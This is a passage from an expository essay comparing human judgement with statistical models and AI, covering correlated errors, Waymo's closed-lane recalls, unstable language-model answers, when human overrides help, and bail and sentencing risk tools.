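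Goldberg's clinicians show how much human judges can have in common. Averaging their 29 ratings raised validity from 0.28 to 0.35, the gain we would expect if any two clinicians' ratings had a correlation of about 0.6. Adding any number of equally good clinicians with the same correlation would have left validity at about 0.35, because averaging cannot remove mistakes that everyone makes.

Shared errors also matter to the individual. Suppose loan officers wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and a model wrongly rejects 10%. If three banks rely on loan officers who make independent mistakes, a good applicant has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of being rejected by all three. If all three banks use the model, the chance is 10%. The model wrongly rejects fewer good applicants at each bank, but it leaves more of them unable to get a loan from any of the three.

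On the other hand, a shared error is easier to find because it leaves a pattern. Someone can also correct it for everyone at once, which is faster than retraining all of a court's bail judges.

### Driverless cars that crash less and drive into closed lanes

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, the taxis had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. They had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers had to judge from the crash reports which ones a person would have reported, so there is some room for error. The advantage also varied by city, from 76% fewer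 crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, with no advantage in the small Austin sample.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports more recent figures from the company itself. In more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles.

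The cars have also made mistakes that a sober driver would recognise. On 19 April 2026, five of them passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes under construction. According to Waymo's filing with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. The defect affected all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

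Human drivers also enter closed lanes when they are drunk, tired or lost, but one drunk driver's mistake does not make six others likely on the same day. The seven cars ran the same software and met the same conditions, so a mistake by one made the same mistake by the others more likely. The regulators' reports do not give a rate for human drivers, so we cannot tell whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often per mile.

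Waymo was able to update its whole fleet quickly, between 16 and 29 June, but the update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another moved to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway in the city. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the state's motor vehicle department calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city and said that the construction closures had caused no collisions or injuries.

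Waymo's cars have failed in the same way, driving into flooded streets in Georgia and Texas and passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations now under investigation happened after the company said it had fixed the problem. It also describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would have remembered that the officer was still there. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed lanes and police hand signals.

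Waymo's safety record is compatible with its recalls. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, notes that human drivers can be impaired or drowsy, or lose concentration. These lapses are a kind of noise that Waymo's cars do not have, but the cars all share the same blind spots. Over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, the IIHS figures imply about 19 for Waymo. Even if the blind spots added another ten, people would still be much safer with Waymo's cars.

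That reasoning works for the city streets where Waymo earned most of its record. It is weaker for freeways, because Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, after the IIHS data end. We can't infer much from a low crash rate on city streets about how the software handles a night-time lane closure at freeway speed. Waymo had moved its cars beyond the conditions in which their errors had been measured, as if someone had used a growth formula that works up to age 12 on a teenager.

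### Language models do not always agree with themselves

Like Goldberg's formula, the hospital forecasts and the driverless cars should repeat the same mistake when given the same input. Language models, including those behind the forecasting bots, do not reliably give the same answer to the same input. They build an answer one piece of text at a time, usually with some deliberate randomness. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely next piece.

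Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether setting the temperature to zero makes models' answers stable. They compiled 500 hard legal questions from real cases, each with the facts, the arguments of two parties and the question of who should win. They then put the same question several times to leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The models' answers sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other. One likely reason is that computers serving many users at once may add the same numbers in a different order. The tiny rounding differences that result can change a close choice between two words, and the rest of the answer follows from the word chosen.

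These were difficult cases, in which human lawyers might also have changed their minds, and companies have since replaced the models. But the result shows that a court can't assume a language model is consistent just because it is a machine. Suppose 90% of a model's answers to one question favour the tenant. Two people who ask that question will get conflicting answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If each asks five times and takes the majority answer, the figure falls to about 2%. Repetition makes the answers more consistent, but if the landlord should have won, the majority answer will be wrong about 99% of the time.

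Differences in wording are a harder problem. The phrasing of a case file doesn't affect a formula, because someone has already turned the file into a fixed list of cues. A language model works from the text itself, so a phrase with no legal importance may affect its answer. A company can store its model's first answer to a question and reuse it, but that doesn't help when another lawyer describes the same facts in different words.

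Some people have proposed using these models to decide what a word in a law ordinarily means. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examines whether models can reliably answer new questions of this type, finds that their answers are unstable, and urges caution. It also cites an argument that the models do not always give the same answer, and that even a stable answer may not measure how ordinary people understand the word. In the error equation, the first problem is noise and the second is bias, so fixing the first does not fix the second.

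Language models can also answer when they have little basis for an answer. A test rewards this if it gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. If a wrong answer loses half a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one in three. First Proof's deduction for wrong answers in mathematics works on this principle. By contrast, a formula with a validity of 0.2 makes predictions close to the average because its cues are weak. A language model that hasn't learned the date of a court ruling has no average date to fall back on, and may give an exact date that is wrong by decades.

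If a model gives three different dates for one ruling when asked repeatedly, it is probably guessing. But a model can also repeat the same wrong date every time. Its answer is then precise but wrong, like the 16 cm given by some of Brunswik's students, and a reader can't detect the error from the answer alone.

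## Combining a person with a model

A lawyer who remembers roughly when a court made a ruling will notice if a language model dates it decades too early, but will get other dates wrong that the model gets right. Many people conclude that the two can work together, each doing the part of the work it does best. MIT Sloan sums up research on people and AI in nearly those words. In the debate between Meehl and his critics, people are best at noticing things and knowing unrecorded facts, while formulas are best at weighing the recorded facts the same way every time.

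An organisation can divide the work in four ways:

- The person supplies the cues, and a formula combines them.
- The person and the model predict separately, and the organisation averages the two predictions.
- The model predicts first, and the person may override it.
- The person predicts first, and the organisation uses a model to find judgements that look inconsistent.

The same person and the same model can do well under one of these arrangements and badly under another.

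### The person supplies the cues

In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, the doctors' scores for each biopsy became useful only when a formula combined them. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, generalise from results like this. They agree with defenders of clinicians that clinicians provide information that a table of past frequencies cannot capture, but they think a fixed rule should turn that information into the final decision. In one of their two studies, models built only from clinicians' speculations did well against regression models. In the other, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgements, and they had no say in how those judgements were combined.

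Part of the reason is that errors cancel. Suppose an interviewer rates seven qualities of a job applicant, and each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are unrelated, the error in the average rating has a standard deviation of only 0.38 points. If a first impression affects all the ratings, so that any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.76 points. An interviewer who gives an overall verdict instead of averaging the ratings adds a further error. The assessors at the food retailer Yu and Kuncel studied lost about half of the validity of their own seven ratings this way.

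This arrangement suits decisions that an organisation makes repeatedly about the same few qualities, as in hiring and parole. It saves less time than a formula that uses only recorded facts, because an expert still has to see every case. It also cannot use facts that don't fit under any heading on the form.

### Averaging the two predictions

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared simple statistical models with managers in five business forecasting situations. In all five, a combination of model and manager beat either one alone. They measured accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. On average, the combination's *R*² was 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast, a gain of 16%, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They recommend a rule that needs no fitting, given in the paper's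 subtitle as "50% Model + 50% Manager".

Whether averaging a person's predictions with a model's helps depends on how similar their mistakes are. The house price model described earlier had a mean squared error of 100 (in thousands of dollars, squared), and the appraiser Adam, who adds noise to the model's predictions, had an error of 200. Suppose a third appraiser, Carl, is as accurate as Adam but works from his own visits to the houses, so his errors are unrelated to the model's. Averaging Adam's predictions with the model's halves his noise and gives an error of 125, which is worse than the model alone. Averaging Carl's with the model's gives an error of (100 + 200)/4 = 75.

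If a person's and a model's errors are unrelated and neither is biased, a plain average of their predictions beats the model alone even when the person's mean squared error is almost three times the model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to about 1.7 times. This is a good reason to have people write down their predictions before they see the model's. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants who saw a model's forecasts first were 8 percentiles away from them on average, compared with 19 for those who forecast without seeing them. Seeing the forecasts made participants more accurate, because the model was better than they were, but it left their predictions with little independent information to add to an average.

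Averaging also gives too little weight to decisive information. If a formula gives a man an 84% chance of going to the cinema, but his nurse knows he is in a hip cast and puts the chance at zero, the average is 42%. Blattberg and Hoch's results favour averaging for routine forecasts, where the manager usually knows a little that is not in the database, but rarely anything decisive.

### How often an override has to be right

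Someone who knows a decisive fact should override the model. Beth, the appraiser, has inside knowledge about 10% of sales, and in those she is almost exactly right, with a mean squared error of 1. In the other sales it is 324, and we can suppose that she adds noise to the model's prediction there, as Adam does. The table shows the overall error under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mean squared error |
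|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 |
| Beth alone | 292 |
| Average of the two in every sale | 143 |
| Beth overrides only in the 10% of sales she knows about | 90 |
| She also overrides in 5% where she only thinks she knows | 101 |
| She also overrides in 20% where she only thinks she knows | 135 |

Each correct override lowers the squared error by 99, from 100 to 1, and each mistaken one raises it by 224, from 100 to 324. If *p* is the share of Beth's overrides that are correct, she breaks even when 99*p* = 224(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 224/323, or about 69%. With five mistaken overrides for every ten correct ones, she is right 67% of the time, so the organisation would do slightly better without her overrides.

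Overrides don't need to be right as often when the model is about to make a large mistake. Suppose Beth learns that a house has a cracked foundation, which makes the model's price $50,000 too high. With prices in thousands of dollars, a correct override lowers the squared error by about 2,500, so she would break even if only one in twelve such overrides were right. It therefore makes sense to act on a broken-leg case even when unsure of the facts, but to act on a vague feeling that the model is a little off only if such feelings are usually right.

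### Hiring managers, sales planners and economists

Few field studies count how many overrides were right. But if overrides make the results worse, they must have fallen below the break-even point.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at different times in different locations. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations. Workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to make more exceptions to the recommendations had worse hires on average. If managers had overruled the test mainly when they knew something it missed, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they have private information.

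The hiring study judged workers by how long they stayed, so a manager who prefers an excellent worker who leaves after six months would look worse than he is. Still, long stays matter a great deal to employers in jobs with high turnover. The results favour giving managers little discretion in such jobs, or entering their impressions as cues in the model. Evidence from bail decisions is similar. About nine in ten of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

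The results are more mixed in sales forecasting. In many companies, a computer forecasts demand for each product, and planners then adjust the forecasts for exceptional circumstances such as a promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm, as one would expect if planners made large changes in response to real news and small ones on a feeling. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic. Fildes and colleagues also built models to remove this bias from the adjusted forecasts.

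Economists seem to forecast better when they adjust their models. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares four prominent forecasters of the American economy, who adjusted their models by hand, with three unadjusted models. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate, with important exceptions. Adjustments also helped more often than not when adjusted and unadjusted forecasts came from the same models.

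A likely reason for the difference is the kind of private information each group has. A planner may know that a supermarket has ordered a promotion, and an economist may know that a strike has begun. Both can also compare their forecasts with the results within months. A hiring manager mostly has an impression from an interview, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. These studies suggest allowing overrides when people have dated, checkable news, and discouraging planners from making small adjustments to the forecast.

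### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

Radiologists often have information that an AI does not, such as whether the patient has a cough. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) tested what happens when they also see the AI's predictions. 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

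The AI used only the X-rays, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A perfect combination of the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own assessment would have been more accurate than 86% of them. In practice, the radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's when they saw its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

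The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when it put the probability of a condition near zero, and harmed their performance when it was uncertain. The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own, where 1 is the correct weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

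Suppose one in five patients has a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients who have it. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The AI bases its estimate on the same shadow and also gives 50%, so the radiologist has no reason to change her estimate. If she counts the shadow a second time, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%. Even if she gives the AI's evidence only a quarter of its weight, she reaches about 59%, which is further from the best estimate than she was before she saw the AI's answer.

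Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray. Their best policy gives the AI the cases where it is confident and most of the rest to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. Even if missing a disease were extremely serious, the policy would involve a radiologist in only about half of the cases. The policy that makes the fewest serious mistakes would also save about $4.90 of the $10 cost of a reading. For this task, the evidence favours dividing the cases between radiologist and AI over having both read the same X-ray. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and a better one would presumably handle a larger share of the cases.

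People can also follow a recommendation too closely. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who fears blame for going against the algorithm. Suppose a bail judge thinks that releasing a defendant who then gets into trouble is four times as bad as jailing a harmless one. She should release anyone whose risk is below 20%. If the algorithm recommends jail and she expects blame to make a bad release twice as bad for her, her cut-off falls to one in nine, or 11%. She will then jail a man whose risk she puts at 15% after considering the recommendation.

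McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that such an algorithm should recommend jail less often and make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Their argument is theoretical, but the second suggestion fits the finding that the radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, so the results mostly concern decisions in which a person could override the AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

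The result depended on which side was stronger. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
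| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. The break-even calculation is consistent with this, because when the person is much less accurate than the model, each mistaken override does more harm and the person has to be right more often to make up for it.

The type of task mattered too. In decisions between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. In tasks such as writing a text or making an image, it scored 0.19 higher. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because a writer can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the AI, whereas in most of the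 decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to prove much.

Neither showing how confident the AI is nor explaining its reasoning made a significant difference to how well people used it, though designers of AI tools often hope that both will help.

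Later work has found the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that updates the earlier one, includes 1,955 results and covers newer, generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also include AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This loss is larger than in 2024, possibly because AI is now better than people more often, though the tasks have also changed.

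*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports a new analysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in the experiments that did, although the evidence is tentative. Without this feedback, people cannot learn when to override the AI. Together, these reviews support giving a person the final say in creative work and in tasks that people do better than the AI, and using the AI alone for decisions in which it is more accurate.

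### Letting people change the forecast a little

Even where the model alone would be best, people may refuse to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the maths percentiles to test whether people would accept a model more readily if they could alter its forecasts. They told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own.

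The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. They seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily much.

In a third experiment, participants made ten forecasts, saw how accurate they had been, and chose a method for ten more. The average errors in the second round, in percentiles, were:

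| Method chosen | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

The gap between the top two methods could easily be due to chance. Participants chose their own method, which could explain some of the other differences, but those offered limited adjustments also did better than those offered unlimited ones.

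Limits work because they cap the error that a mistaken override can add. Suppose Beth can change the model's price by no more than $5,000. If she has no real information, her change adds at most 25 to the squared error. If she knows the true price, she can reduce the squared error from 100 to about 42. Her overrides then reduce the overall error if more than about 30% of them are right, compared with 69% without the limit. In the last row of the earlier table, where she is right a third of the time, the limit would reduce the overall error from 135 to at most 99.

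But the limit also prevents her from acting fully on important news. For the house with the cracked foundation, she could take only $5,000 off a price that is $50,000 too high. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information the model lacks. Their participants had no such information, so the results favour limited adjustment for routine forecasts made without it. An organisation could keep the limit for ordinary cases and allow larger changes when the person names a specific fact as the reason and someone records the outcome.

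### Using a model to find inconsistent judgements

All of the models described so far need data on outcomes or a person's weights before they can give advice. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested a tool that only checks for inconsistencies between a person's judgements. They asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments from facts such as floor area and number of rooms, and then to review their estimates.

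The tool picks out pairs of apartments that a participant has ranked differently from most people. For example, someone may have valued apartment A at $600,000 and apartment B at $900,000 when most people would expect A to cost more. The participant sees the two side by side and can change either price. The researchers built the tool by asking 800 other people which of two apartments was more expensive and fitting a model to their answers, so it doesn't need the apartments' actual prices.

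Some participants instead saw price estimates from an ordinary model trained on actual sale listings. Others simply looked through their estimates again.

| Kind of review | Average improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Looking again, one apartment at a time | about $7,600 (could be chance) |
| Pairs that clash with most people's ranking | $33,132 |
| A model's price estimates | $104,863 |

Participants who reviewed clashing pairs also agreed more with one another afterwards, although again the model's price estimates had a much larger effect. Reviewing randomly chosen pairs did not help, so the gain depended on which pairs they reviewed. Telling participants that most people disagreed with their ranking made no significant difference beyond showing them the pair.

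A company with good outcome data should therefore use it to train an ordinary model. The pair-finding tool is for work where the right answer is unknown or expensive to find out, as when several reviewers assess papers for a conference. It also lets participants use private information, because someone who knows why apartment B is worth more can leave both prices unchanged. But it can only detect ranking errors. Someone who valued every apartment at half its price would still rank them all correctly, so the tool would find nothing to review.

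## Delegating high-stakes decisions

Mistakes in high-stakes decisions can be permanent. A defendant who loses a job while in jail, or a patient whom a doctor sends home during a heart attack, may never recover, whereas someone who prices an apartment wrongly can change the price a month later. In high-stakes decisions, acting needlessly and failing to act can also do very different amounts of harm, and an average of squared errors does not reflect the difference.

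### When one error costs more than the other

A hypothetical hospital sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom are having a heart attack. It can leave admissions to a model that admits everyone above a fixed level of risk, or to a doctor whose decisions vary from day to day but who tends to be cautious.

| | Missed heart attacks | Needless admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 70 |
| Doctor | 15 | 200 |

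The model makes 100 errors and the doctor 215, so the hospital should choose the model if all errors are equally bad. If a missed heart attack is 20 times as bad as a needless admission, the model's errors have a weighted total of 670 (30 × 20 + 70) and the doctor's 500, so the doctor is the better choice. The two are equally good when a missed heart attack is about nine times as bad as a needless admission.

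The doctor does better only because the model's cut-off is too high for a hospital that considers a missed heart attack so much worse than a needless admission. If the risk scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the hospital can lower the cut-off until the model also misses only 15 heart attacks. The model's needless admissions then rise to about 164, still fewer than the doctor's 200. In general, if a missed case is *c* times as bad as a needless admission, the hospital should admit anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is about 5% when *c* is 20. Choosing *c* is a moral judgement that data cannot settle. Doctors make this judgement too, usually without stating it and perhaps differently from day to day.

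Remus and Jenicke are therefore right to object that accuracy figures ignore how serious different mistakes are. Dawes's reply that they did not specify how serious each mistake was has some merit, because a formula can use any cut-off, so differences in seriousness don't by themselves favour clinicians. His defence of correlations as a measure for choosing among candidates is weaker, because a correlation reflects the whole ranking, while the decision depends on the order of people near the cut-off. Two methods with similar correlations can differ a great deal there.

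### New York's bail judges against an algorithm

Bail is a good test of delegation because New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released failed to appear. The researchers built an algorithm to predict failure to appear from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race. The algorithm added together the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. The researchers tested it on defendants whose records they had not used to build it.

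Bail judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. A comparison of strict and lenient judges suggests that they were not just knowingly taking the risk because they disliked jailing people. The judges saw similar defendants because New York, too, assigned cases almost at random. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more. If the two groups differed only in strictness, the extra people jailed should have been the riskiest of those whom the most lenient judges released, all of them within the top 12% by predicted risk. Only a third came from that group, and the rest came from throughout the range.

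This comparison also avoids the problem of unobserved outcomes, because the researchers started with people whom the lenient bail judges had released and whose outcomes the court had recorded. They removed these people one by one, starting with those at highest predicted risk, until the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. The stricter judges had reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of people in the algorithm's order would have reduced them by 20.1%, and the algorithm could have matched the 9.9% reduction by raising the jailing rate by only 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6.

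To jail fewer people, a city would have to release some defendants whom bail judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. On that assumption, releasing the same number of people, but choosing those the algorithm rated least risky, would have cut failures to appear in court by 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have cut jailing by 42%, from 26.4% of defendants to 15.4%, with no increase in failures to appear.

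These figures are too high if bail judges saw something that the records lack, such as a gang tattoo. The researchers also tried the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient bail judges would have failed to appear if released. The gain was then about 14% fewer failures to appear or 19% fewer people in jail, which is 58% and 44% of the respective original estimates. Much of the gain survives because it comes mainly from jailing high-risk people whom bail judges had released, and the court had recorded what those people did.

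The algorithm also did better than each of the 25 bail judges with the most cases. But this comparison relied on the assumption that jailed defendants resemble released ones, so it could miss a few judges who made good use of private information, like the one in ten whom Angelova and colleagues found in another city.

A standard logistic regression, which is close to a weighted sum of the cues, also beat the bail judges, but the more complex algorithm's gain over the judges was a quarter larger. The two methods agreed on 73% of cases when each picked out the riskiest quarter of defendants, but on only 31% when each picked out the riskiest 1%. Of the released defendants whom only the complex algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, 54% failed to appear, compared with 40% of those whom only the regression placed there. A complex model is therefore most worth fitting when a decision concerns a few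 extreme cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's test by training a model to predict the bail judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They used this model to choose which extra defendants to jail, again from among those the most lenient judges had released.

| Who chose the extra 6.6 points of defendants to jail | Reduction in failures to appear |
|---|---|
| The second most lenient fifth of bail judges | 9.9% |
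| A model of bail judges' decisions | 13.4% |
| The algorithm trained on outcomes | 20.1% |

Part of the model's advantage might come from pooling many bail judges, but models fitted to individual judges with at least 5,000 cases also did better than those judges' actual decisions. On average, then, New York's bail judges made their decisions worse by departing from their usual policy.

An algorithm can do well on its target by doing badly on something else that bail judges care about, so Kleinberg and colleagues also checked violent crime and the racial and ethnic makeup of the jailed population. With the number of releases held constant, the algorithm trained only on failures to appear would also have reduced arrests for new violent crimes by 15%. Black and Hispanic people would have made up 90.1% of those jailed, compared with 88.9% under the bail judges. When the researchers capped the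 number of people jailed from each group at the judges' level, the algorithm kept almost all of its gain.

### What happened when courts adopted such tools

The estimated gains in New York depend on bail judges following the algorithm every time. Kleinberg and colleagues write that only a real-world experiment could show what judges would do. Several American states have given their courts simpler risk scores, and the results have been much less impressive.

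In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving its courts a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies, along with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike but got different recommendations. Those who just qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But courts gave leniency to fewer than half of those the tool recommended for it. Overall, courts locked up as many non-violent offenders as before, and the paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the score less over time.

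Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If courts had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with the actual rise of 4 points. The later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that following the recommendations strictly would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for the young. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much mercy young offenders deserve, which courts can't determine from a prediction of reoffending.

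Stevenson and Doleac think that earlier simulations, including the one for New York, may exaggerate how badly judges predict. A bail judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may know the risk and accept it. This concern is fair, but it can't explain the whole New York result. The model of bail judges' decisions used defendants' ages, so it would have copied any leniency towards the young, and it still did better than the judges. Sentencing is a harder case for algorithms than bail. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because sentences also serve to punish and deter, so a better forecast of reoffending does not necessarily produce a better sentence.

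Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders that allowed courts to give longer sentences to those at high risk, but average sentences for sex offenders fell. Many of the sentencing judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame, which made it easier for them to be lenient.

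Kentucky provides a cleaner test of that idea. Its bail judges already saw each defendant's predicted risk when, in June 2011, the state also began to recommend release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges learned nothing new about any defendant, so a better prediction could not have changed their decisions, as Albright (2024) notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Yet lenient decisions rose by about 50% for defendants near the cut-off, although an undated abstract by Albright gives the rise as 30–40%. Albright argues that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that introduced it. McLaughlin and Spiess had made a similar theoretical argument.

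This result also casts doubt on some of the evidence from New York. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that bail judges misjudge risk, citing a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that randomly gave half of 16 bail judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges made decisions closer to the guidelines, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the judges' earlier decisions were not the best they could make. But the guidelines may have changed the judges' fears as well as their knowledge.

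Neither tool made treatment more equal between Black and white defendants. In Kentucky, Black defendants benefited less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because bail judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less. In Virginia, racial gaps in sentences did not change detectably statewide, but they grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the score most. Part of the reason was that courts were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

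*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk tools in criminal courts and concludes that they have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. This is compatible with the New York simulation, because most courts use older, simpler scores and let people overrule them freely. But a county that only shows its bail judges a score shouldn't expect anything like 42% fewer people in jail.

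### Whom to test for a heart attack

Hospitals face a similar problem of missing outcomes, because test results exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. But if an untested patient later returns with a heart attack or dies, the records can reveal the mistake. In 2022 the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the New York study, and the physician Ziad Obermeyer published an analysis of emergency patients that used such records. They trained a model to predict heart attacks and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test.

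The doctors made both kinds of error. They tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and these tests seldom found anything. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. Fear of missing a heart attack could explain the unnecessary tests, and pressure to save money could explain the missing ones, but neither easily explains both. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that the doctors judged risk too simply and gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

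The doctors may sometimes have had good reasons not to test a high-risk patient, such as frailty. The researchers therefore compared shifts that tested many patients with shifts that tested few, since patients arrive on a particular shift largely by chance, and the comparison supported their conclusion. If they are right, testing more or fewer patients overall would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, whereas choosing different patients to test could reduce both. But as in New York, the analysis looked back at past decisions, and doctors given the model's advice might not have followed it.

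### Reasons to keep a person that have nothing to do with accuracy

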